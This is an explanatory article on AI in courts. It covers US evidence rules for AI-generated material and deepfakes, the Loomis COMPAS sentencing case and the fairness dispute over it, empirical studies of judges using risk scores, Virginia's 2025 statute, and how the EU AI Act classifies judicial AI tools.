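# AI in court: who may decide a case, and what AI-made evidence a court may accept

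## What courts decide, what counts as evidence, and where AI enters

A court settles a dispute by establishing what happened and applying the law to it. The person or body that does this is called the adjudicator, and may be a judge, a jury, a tribunal, or an arbitrator the parties have chosen. Artificial intelligence (AI) now enters cases in two ways. Some judges use it for research, risk estimates or drafting while making the decision, which raises the question of who is responsible for the result. Parties also submit AI-made material as argument or evidence, and the court must decide whether it can rely on that material.

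A 2020 US statute defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. This covers both a program that rates a defendant's chance of reoffending and a chatbot that writes a legal brief, although the two work and fail in different ways. A draft rule in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, uses the same definition. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence.

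### One claim, from filing to judgment

Suppose a shopkeeper says that a delivery van reversed into her shopfront, and the delivery company says its van was never there. In a US civil court, she first files a complaint, which sets out the facts she alleges and the legal ground for compensation. The company files an answer. Later, both sides file briefs that cite earlier rulings to support their arguments.

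Lawyers on either side may draft these papers with a language model, which can introduce fabricated citations, meaning references to rulings or quotations that do not exist. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far, based on patterns learned from a large body of writing. A case name, volume number and page can be a likely continuation even if no court issued the ruling, so a fabricated citation may get through unless a person or program checks it against a real collection of cases.

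The parties then exchange evidence. A neighbour signs a statement about what he saw. He may have asked a chatbot to tidy his wording, and the chatbot may have added a detail he never noticed. The shopkeeper has a phone video that shows the van and its number plate. The company suspects it is a deepfake, meaning audio, video, image or text that someone fabricated or altered with generative AI and presents as genuine. She may also have altered the video innocently, by running a real but blurry recording through software that sharpened it and filled in the digits. Her engineer has used a crash-reconstruction program to estimate the van's speed and angle.

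Before or during trial, the company may ask the judge to exclude some of this evidence. The trier of fact, which is either the jury or a judge sitting alone, hears what remains and decides what happened. The judge also has to find and interpret the law, perhaps with an AI research tool. In a trial without a jury, the judge then writes a judgment with reasons, perhaps starting from a language model's draft. The losing party can appeal.

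An error does more damage the later it enters the proceedings. The company's lawyer has a strong incentive to look up the cases cited in the shopkeeper's brief, and could catch an invented one. But if the invented case first appears in the judge's draft, both parties have finished arguing and may not be able to object until an appeal.

### Support, delegation and the tools themselves

In decision support, a human adjudicator considers a tool's output before deciding. Delegation means that the output settles the outcome, whether or not a human signs it. A judge who reads a machine's summary of the van case, compares it with the file and reaches her own view has used decision support. If she signs a machine-written judgment without examining it, she has delegated the decision, though her signature would look the same in both cases.

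People who are neither lazy nor acting in bad faith can still accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. In *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, the law professor Andrea Roth describes a closely related danger, that fact-finders may miss errors and bias in algorithmic tools because the tools appear objective and their workings are secret. A rule that a human must make the final decision therefore doesn't settle how much of the deciding that human does.

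How a judge can check an AI tool depends on what kind of tool it is. A predictive scoring tool converts a set list of facts about a person, such as age and earlier arrests, into a number or a risk category. Researchers can compare thousands of its scores with what those people later did to measure how often it errs and for whom, but a judge can't tell from that comparison whether the score is right for the person in front of her. Generative language models produce open-ended text, which can contain errors anywhere, such as a wrong date, a misread clause or an omitted argument. To check a model's summary properly, the judge has to read the documents behind it, so the summary no longer saves her that work.

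### Admissibility and weight

Evidence is admissible if the trier of fact may consider it. Its weight is how much the trier of fact believes it. US federal courts decide admissibility under the Federal Rules of Evidence; states have their own codes, many of them similar. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) sets out the federal requirements. Evidence must first be relevant, which is an easy standard to meet because it need only have "any tendency" to make a fact that matters more or less probable (Rule 401). The judge may still exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof (Rule 403).

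Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides whether evidence is admissible. Rule 104(e) lets each party still challenge the weight of the evidence she admits. If the judge admits the video, the company can call an expert to tell the jury that the shadows fall the wrong way. If she excludes it, the jury should never learn of it. In a trial without a jury, the judge also weighs the evidence, so if she excludes the video, she must disregard it even though she has already watched it.

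Rule 1101(d) exempts sentencing, bail decisions and the issuing of warrants from all the federal evidence rules except those on privilege, which protect confidences such as those between lawyer and client. A score that a federal judge consults at sentencing therefore does not have to meet the tests that would apply to the van video or the engineer's analysis at trial.

### Authentication and reliability

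Authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. That party is the proponent, and the party resisting the item is the opponent. Reliability concerns whether a method gives correct results often enough, and whether someone applied it properly in this case. The engineer can authenticate a printout by testifying that it came from her reconstruction program on a given day, but that testimony would not show whether the program calculates speeds correctly.

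Rule 901 governs authentication and lists ways to do it. A witness who knows the item can vouch for it, someone familiar with a voice can identify it, and distinctive contents or circumstances can tie a message to its sender. Rule 902 allows some items to be authenticated without a live witness, including records from an electronic system that a qualified person certifies in writing. Furman points out in the notes to a draft rule on AI evidence that such a certificate does not prove that the system's conclusions are reliable.

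The rules blur the line between authenticity and reliability in one place. Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate an item by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result", which is a claim about reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examined nineteen federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss authentication under this provision. The proponent had relied on it in only two of them, but courts still confused the two questions. One Louisiana federal court, dealing with Google Earth screenshots of a roof, drew on an appeal ruling under which the proponent would have to establish the program's reliability and accuracy. That is much harder than showing that the images were Google Earth screenshots. The sample is small and would not include disputes that judges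 resolved without a written opinion.

The evidence professor Edward Imwinkelried wants the provision repealed. Furman's committee agrees that it is "an odd fit" among the authentication rules, but has kept it for now because it may be useful for simple devices such as electronic scales. None of the nineteen cases in the essay involved such a device. Most involved phones, computers or systems of similar complexity.

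### Two standards of proof and one video

US law has two standards for how sure a judge must be before she lets the jury see the van video. The choice between them comes up throughout the current argument about deepfakes.

Rule 901(a) requires "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is genuine. The Supreme Court explained this kind of standard in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988). The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the fact more likely true than not, and need not believe it herself. Most other admissibility questions under Rule 104(a) require a preponderance of the evidence, a stricter standard under which the judge herself must be persuaded that the fact is more likely true than not. That standard comes from *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), another Supreme Court ruling, and does not appear in the rule's current text. A proposed amendment,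 open for comment from 14 August 2026 to 15 February 2027, would add it (U.S. Courts, 2026).

Suppose the neighbour testifies that he watched the accident and that the video matches his memory of it. The company's expert answers that the number plate flickers in a way typical of generated video. After hearing both, the judge puts the chance that the video is genuine at 40 per cent.

Under Rule 901, the judge still admits the video and lets the jury decide, because a reasonable jury could believe the neighbour. If she had to apply the preponderance standard, she would exclude it, because 40 per cent falls short of more likely than not. The video would fail both standards if nobody could vouch for it and nothing in it tied it to the street or the day.

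The lower standard suits ordinary cases because it is easy to apply and leaves disputes of fact to the jury. But it relies heavily on witnesses like the neighbour, and Furman notes that a person with knowledge of an event may sincerely believe a fake recording of it is real. An honest witness is then enough to get the fake before the jury. His committee therefore holds a draft rule in reserve that would apply the preponderance standard once an opponent produces real evidence of fabrication.

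Neither standard decides who wins. In a civil case, the shopkeeper must still prove her whole claim to the trier of fact, usually by a preponderance of the evidence, while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Expert opinion

The engineer's analysis has to pass a harder test than the video, because jurors cannot judge crash physics from their own experience. Rule 702 requires that a witness be qualified as an expert by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The proponent must then show the judge that four things are more likely than not true:

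- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the trier of fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Under an older test, from the 1923 appeal ruling *Frye v. United States*, a court admits expert opinion based on a scientific technique only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique as reliable. In 1993, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals Inc* that the Federal Rules had displaced *Frye* in federal trials, though some state courts still use it. Under *Daubert*, the judge decides whether the method is reliable, considering whether it can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and its general acceptance.

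The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for federal judges, explains that a judge once had to ask what the scientific community accepted but since the change has had to determine reliability herself. That is difficult for someone without technical training when the method is a neural network. In practice, courts seldom kept expert testimony out, according to a review of cases after *Daubert* described in the committee notes in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023). The notes also distinguish reliability from correctness, so the shopkeeper has to show that her engineer's method is sound but doesn't first have to prove that its answer is right. Opponents still usually attack what *Daubert* called "shaky but admissible evidence" through cross-examination and contrary evidence.

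Some judges took that last idea too far and let juries decide questions that Rule 702 assigns to judges, such as whether an expert had enough data. A 2023 amendment therefore added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule's text.

Rule 702, however, covers testimony by a witness. It applies to the engineer's testimony when she relies on AI software to reach her opinion. It is unclear whether the rule applies when the shopkeeper offers the software's output through an employee who only ran it, so the committee has drafted a Rule 707 to cover that case.

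### Rules built for human witnesses

Much of evidence law assumes that information comes from a person. Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the current trial or hearing and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies. The committee's introductory note in the U.S. Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) bases this rule on how people judge testimony, which is by the witness's perception, memory and narration. The neighbour may have seen badly, forgotten, or described the scene ambiguously, or he may be lying. If he testifies in court, he takes an oath, the jury watches him, and the company's lawyer can question him on each point. Those safeguards are missing if the shopkeeper repeats what he told her instead.

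A program cannot take an oath or answer a lawyer's questions, and Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion. *Machine Testimony* (Roth, 2017) illustrates the consequence with the prosecution of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado for illegally re-entering the United States. He said that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. One officer testified that she had taken satellite coordinates at the scene and typed them into Google Earth, which placed a labelled tack north of the border. The federal appeals court accepted that a tack placed by hand would be "classic hearsay", but held that the hearsay rule did not apply because the program had placed this one. It left doubts about accuracy to the rules on authentication or to judicial notice, by which a judge accepts a fact that nobody can reasonably dispute.

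That result makes sense for a well-tested map, but it is harder to justify for a complex program that a company built for litigation and whose code it keeps secret. Roth argues that such machines have weaknesses similar to those of human witnesses, and she calls these "black box" dangers. A program may give false answers by design, because of what programmers wrote or what the system learned from data. Its output may be ambiguous, or it may analyse an event wrongly. Calling a human expert may not expose these problems, since an expert who simply reads out a program's result can give it what Roth calls a "veneer of scrutiny".

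She thinks the move towards machines, which happened in large part because human witnesses are fallible, has on the whole made fact-finding more accurate. She does not conclude that courts should exclude machine evidence as they exclude hearsay. She proposes testing programs before anyone uses them in a case, and giving the opponent access to them before trial, including to the source code where meaningful scrutiny requires it. In the van case, the company's own engineer could then rerun the reconstruction with a different road surface or vehicle weight and see whether the answer changes.

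## Risk scores at sentencing and bail: State v. Loomis

A judge deciding on bail or a sentence may consider material that the evidence rules would exclude from a trial. In several US states, this includes a score estimating the defendant's risk of committing another crime. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the defendant could see his score but not how a private company had calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the sentencing judge to consider the score, but set conditions meant to keep it from determining the sentence.

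### How the score reached the judge

Prosecutors in La Crosse County said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three on terms that still let the judge consider them.

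The judge then ordered a presentence report, which gives a court background on the offender. The report had an assessment attached from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a news investigation, reported that the scores are based on 137 questions and that the factors include education and whether the defendant has a job. A bar chart shows the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale of one to ten. A separate part, which Loomis did not object to, lists needs such as housing or treatment for substance abuse.

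COMPAS is probably much simpler than a language model. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports that studies that tried to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it is close to a weighted sum, in which each fact adds or subtracts points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one crime-risk tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, that relied on advanced machine learning.

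Loomis scored high on all three measures of risk. The presentence report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison, but the prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two consecutive sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision, against a maximum of seventeen and a half years.

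### Three objections and the court's answers

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that using the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said it denied him a sentence that was based on accurate information and tailored to him, and that it counted his gender against him.

Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treats its calculation as a trade secret. He cited earlier rulings in favour of defendants who had not been allowed to see their presentence reports. The court thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers listed in it, including one that gave his number of previous arrests as twelve, and he could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. Loomis also said that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert*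 test for expert evidence. The court did not consider that argument because the evidence rules do not apply at sentencing.

This answer covers the program's inputs and outputs, but not how the program turns one into the other. Loomis could have corrected the file if it had recorded twenty arrests instead of twelve, but he had no way to show that the program gave arrests too much weight. Defendants face a similar claim of secrecy over the source code of forensic software.

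On individual sentencing, the defence expert compared COMPAS to the way insurers sort drivers into risk groups. The court accepted much of this comparison and quoted the state's Department of Corrections, which explains that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age, and has a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court said due process would be in question if such a score were the determinative factor. But it held that a judge who considers the score alongside other factors has more information about the person. It expected judges to disregard a score that did not fit, much as the department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 per cent of cases.

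Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, which showed how little anyone in the courtroom knew about the program. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each man with other men. The court held that using gender made the predictions more accurate either way, since men on average reoffend more than women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, which is a separate constitutional ground. The Supreme Court has struck down a law on that ground even though the law relied on accurate generalisations about young men.

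### The limits and the written warnings

The court upheld the sentence and set rules for later ones. A judge may use a COMPAS score to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the conditions of supervision. The judge may not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determinative factor in the decision about supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and warn the judge in writing that:

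- Northpointe's claim of secrecy has prevented disclosure of how the program weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a study to check it on a Wisconsin population, and it needs constant monitoring and adjustment;
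- COMPAS was meant for corrections staff deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Other states had gone further in favour of scores. Kentucky, for example, requires sentencing judges to consider them.

The Wisconsin limits are hard to apply together. A judge may use the score to assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but not to decide whether to send him to prison. For Loomis those were nearly the same question, because ruling out probation meant prison. The court avoided the difficulty by finding that the judge had given the score "little or no weight". It relied on the judge's statement, at a hearing after sentencing, that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score.

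Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may consider COMPAS by observing it and weighing it with other factors, but may not depend on it for the sentence. This distinction is close to the one between decision support and delegation, and it is just as hard to detect from what a judge signs.

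### Weighing a score without seeing how it works

To weigh a score properly, a judge needs to know how much it adds to what she already knows. The judge in Loomis's case said that Loomis's record and crime suggested he would fail on supervision, and that the high scores "reinforced" this. But COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, so they reflected much of the same record the judge had already considered and supported his conclusion less than they seemed to. A judge who knew how many points came from past arrests could allow for this overlap, but Northpointe keeps that information secret.

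Published tests of accuracy might still make up for a secret formula, since people often rely sensibly on instruments they can't explain, provided the instruments have a good record. Researchers usually report that accuracy as the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffended than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. The tools therefore gave the higher score to the person who reoffended about two times in three.

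But an AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A judge who sees a score of eight would also want to know how many people with that score go on to reoffend, and whether the figure holds in her state. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies report calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. In 2016 the evidence on COMPAS was mixed. A 2007 report for California's prison department found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study for the same department called it reliable. Wisconsin had no study of its own. So the sentencing judge had neither the formula nor local evidence of its accuracy, and the warnings give judges reasons to trust the score less but no way to work out how much less.

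Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She also reported that the justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe. She cited a study in which four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS did. If that holds generally, courts could stop using the secret formula without losing accuracy.

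### The dispute over false alarms

The warning about minority offenders drew partly on ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, seven weeks before the ruling. The reporters obtained scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests within two years. They treated scores of five or more as higher risk. They could compare scores with two full years of records for 7,214 people.

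COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants who did not reoffend. It had wrongly given low scores to 28 per cent of black defendants who did reoffend and 48 per cent of white defendants who did.

Northpointe disputed the analysis. According to ProPublica, the company replied that the test was informative, because 60 per cent accuracy is better than a coin flip, and unbiased, because it correctly sorted black and white defendants at roughly the same rate. ProPublica's own counts support the second point if "correctly sorted" refers to people with higher-risk scores. Of those, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica answered that defendants wrongly classified as future criminals see the test differently.

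*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building ProPublica's dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate, which fell from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent after correction. The error therefore also inflated the shares of higher-risk labels that proved correct, which had helped Northpointe's case. It had little effect on the false alarm rates at the centre of ProPublica's case.

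### Why both sides could be right

The two measures conflict whenever groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 50 per cent of Group A and 30 per cent of Group B reoffend. In each group, a tool labels 70 per cent of reoffenders high risk, and 60 per cent of the people it labels high risk reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
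| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| All high-risk labels, if 60% are right | 583 | 350 |
| False alarms | 233 | 140 |
| False alarms as a share of non-reoffenders | 47% | 20% |

In Group A, the 350 correct high-risk labels make up 60 per cent of all high-risk labels, so there are about 583 in total (350 divided by 0.6). This means about 233 of the 500 people who would not have reoffended are wrongly labelled high-risk. The same calculation for Group B gives 140 of 700. Someone who would not have reoffended is therefore more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk in Group A as in Group B, even though high-risk labels are correct equally often in both groups.

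The general relationship is:

false alarm rate = share of reoffenders caught × (wrong labels ÷ right labels) × (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders)

The first two terms are the same for both groups here, so the whole gap comes from the last, which is 1 for Group A and 3/7 for Group B. Adjusting the tool could lower Group A's false alarm rate to 20 per cent as well, or 100 people, while still catching 350 reoffenders. A high-risk label would then be right 78 per cent of the time in Group A and 60 per cent in Group B, so a judge would have to know the defendant's group to interpret the label. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool raises no false alarms.

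In Broward County, by ProPublica's counts, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, and COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black reoffenders. If it had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its labels had been right equally often, the false alarm rates would still have been about 45 per cent for black defendants and 27 per cent for white defendants. Most of the gap therefore follows from the different reoffending rates. But those are rates of new arrests, which depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes, so the arithmetic does not prove that the scores were fair.

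If a Wisconsin judge responds to the warning about minority offenders by discounting a black defendant's high score, she may be correcting a score that is right about as often as a white defendant's high score. She would also be adjusting the sentence by race, and defendants have a due process right not to be sentenced on that basis. If she ignores the warning, black defendants who would not reoffend will keep receiving high scores more often than white defendants who would not reoffend.

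The Florida data are also relevant to Loomis's complaint about gender. Of the women rated high risk, 47.5 per cent reoffended, compared with 61.2 per cent of the men. This difference supports the Wisconsin court's view that a tool which ignores gender can misjudge people, in this case by overstating women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe offered a version designed for women, but Broward County did not use it.

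### What judges do with scores

Error rates measure only the tool's accuracy, but Loomis's sentence also depended on how the judge used the score. The judge said the score made no difference, and nobody could rerun the hearing without it to check. Researchers can, however, compare decisions made with and without a score across many cases.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia's use of risk assessment in sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response, but they systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests they had aims besides preventing reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration rates.

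An early estimate shows that the score could still matter a good deal to an individual. Doleac reported in a 2019 announcement of a talk on the research that a score just above the "low-risk" cutoff raised the likelihood of incarceration by 6 to 7 percentage points. People just above and just below the cutoff should have nearly the same underlying risk, so a jump in incarceration there suggests that the label caused it. The estimate applies to defendants near the cutoff, not to everyone who received a score.

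A randomised trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, provided a stronger test. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine factors drawn from age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It rates the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then combines the ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which allows release without a deposit. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the PSA's results.

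*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from the trial. The judge's decision matched what the tool would have recommended in 69.9 per cent of the 943 cases without the PSA, and matched its actual recommendation in 75.5 per cent of the 948 cases with it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The use of cash bail was about the same, at 25.2 per cent of cases without the PSA and 25.6 per cent with it.

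It is harder to establish whether the decisions got better. A mistake means requiring cash from someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond, or giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Researchers cannot observe how the people required to pay cash would have behaved on a signature bond, but random assignment lets them compare error rates anyway. Both sets of cases should contain the same proportion of people who would misbehave on a signature bond, so that unknown proportion cancels out when researchers subtract one error rate from the other. They can then calculate the difference using only data on the people who received signature bonds.

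Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy with the PSA. They estimated that the tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crime, and that it tended to recommend cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. The judge's frequent departures from the recommendations therefore look sensible, at least as a whole. These results come from one county and concern bail, where the judge is trying to predict behaviour over a fairly short period. Sentencing also involves punishment and deterrence, which a risk score doesn't measure.

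Small average effects can hide changes for particular groups. An earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect but suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky. The PSA does not use gender, so any such difference must have come from how the judge responded to it. In another study of bail, Alex Albright of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis found that recommendations to be lenient widened the gap in lenient bail between black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because decision-makers varied in how far they followed the advice.

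Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. This somewhat eases the fear that judges will simply obey a number. It also weakens the case for introducing scores, since they can't improve decisions much if judges mostly set them aside.

### Virginia's 2025 statute

Virginia has since added a requirement for a human decision-maker to its criminal procedure code. In *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (WVTF, 2025), Delegate Cliff Hayes, who sponsored the bill, said it aimed to prevent "over-reliance on artificial intelligence tools" in criminal justice. The bill's wording became looser as it advanced, and the law does not ban risk scores, whereas a draft in India would ban them for bail.

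The original bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), required a qualified person to review and approve a tool's recommendation before using it. That person also had to record the recommendation and the reasons for accepting, modifying or rejecting it. Legislators dropped the record-keeping duty, and the version they first passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *HB 1642* (2025), instead prohibited any decision made "solely on the basis of" an AI tool's recommendation or prediction. The Governor's amendments then replaced that prohibition.

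The final text, in the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), covers decisions from pretrial detention to sentencing, parole and rehabilitation. The judicial officer or other responsible person must make these decisions, and none may be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Any use of an AI recommendation or prediction can be challenged in whatever ways the law already permits. The law defines AI tools to include any algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, so it covers simple points systems as well as machine learning.

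"Involvement" is a weaker requirement than the one it replaced. Suppose a judge detains everyone a tool rates as high risk and releases everyone else, without considering anything else. The earlier version would have prohibited this, because the tool's recommendation would be the only basis for the decision. Under the final text, the judge can say that a human was involved. A defendant would have to argue that a judge who only applies the rating has not "made" the decision, a word the statute does not define.

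The section also creates no right to see how a tool calculates its score. Wisconsin's court requires judges who use COMPAS to name other reasons for their decision, but the Virginia section does not. A Virginia defendant who suspects that a judge simply followed the score may therefore have little to show an appeal court. The original bill would have given him a written record of the recommendation and the judge's reasons for accepting it.

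## Laws that reserve the decision for a human: the EU and Italy

Virginia's statute requires a human to be involved in a decision but does not specify how much that person must do. In Europe, several overlapping laws address the same question. The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, much as product-safety law regulates machinery. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions computers make about people, and a separate directive does the same in criminal matters. Italy and France also have rules specifically about court decisions. Only Italy's rule reserves a judge's whole decision for a human in binding terms.

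### Which court tools are high-risk

The AI Act bans a few practices and applies most of its other requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar tools in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

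The main guide to which AI systems count as high-risk is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May. The Commission notes in the general part that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The authorities that supervise the market will probably use them as a benchmark anyway, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

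The Act joins the two judicial tasks with "and", but the Commission treats them as alternatives, so helping with either one is enough. Its examples for courts include:

| What the tool does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment, or a decision in a small claim | High-risk |
| Reads the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Outside point 8(a) |
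| Transcribes hearings | Outside point 8(a) |
| Assigns cases by judges' specialisation and workload | Outside point 8(a) |
| Builds a chronology of events from the evidence | Outside point 8(a) |
| Sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Polishes the style of a judgment that a judge has written | Exempt |
| Checks a judge's draft for factual questions it has missed | Exempt |

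The chronology example is doubtful. The Commission reasons that a chronology tool organises material without evaluating it or drawing conclusions. But if two documents give different times for the same event, the tool must choose one or show both, and choosing one is a finding of fact. The Commission also excludes transcription, while accepting that mistakes in a transcript may affect fundamental rights.

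Classification also depends on who the tool is for. Software for the parties, their lawyers or experts they hire falls outside point 8(a). Software for an expert appointed by the court could fall within it, because that expert may be acting on the court's behalf. If the shopkeeper's engineer used a crash-reconstruction program, point 8(a) would not apply, but it could apply to a program intended for engineers who report to the court.

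### Exemptions for preparatory work

Article 6(3) lets a provider, usually the company that develops the system, treat a listed system as not high-risk if it is intended only to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
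- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

Providers assess for themselves whether a tool meets the conditions, though the European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. A tool does preparatory work if it gives the judge general information, such as a list of the legal provisions on damage to property. It goes beyond preparation if it evaluates the particular case or recommends a result. Scoring or ranking material, or labelling it "useful" or "less useful", is unlikely to count as a narrow procedural task.

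A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their behaviour or reliability. A tool like COMPAS would therefore not be exempt if an EU court used it at sentencing. A provider also cannot gain an exemption by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission assesses their combined effect on the decision.

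Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a listed system either. The Commission reasons that a reviewer cannot change the system's purpose. Under Virginia's law, by contrast, human involvement makes the decision lawful.

### Whether the Act forbids an AI judge

The AI Act regulates AI judges but does not forbid them. Recital 61 comes closest to a ban. Under it, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law that explain its purpose. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that they have no binding legal force. A court can use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but no article of the Act bans automated judgments.

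Article 5's list of banned practices does not include judging. The nearest item is predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The European Commission states that classifying a system as high-risk does not prohibit it. One of its high-risk examples is a system that generates "(draft) decisions" in small claims.

A court would probably treat a machine that replaces a judicial authority as covered by point 8(a), even though the point refers only to tools that "assist" one. Otherwise, the duties that apply to an assisting tool might not apply to a fully automated one. Any prohibition has to come from elsewhere, and the Commission notes that other EU or national law may restrict a system that the Act allows.

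### Oversight and explanations

Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help this person stay aware of automation bias.

Article 26 also requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, here the court) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Judges-in-the-loop?*, an article on the Act's effect on courts, points out that courts may well give this role to the judges who use the tool. Each judge would then review every output and choose whether to override, disregard or defer to it.

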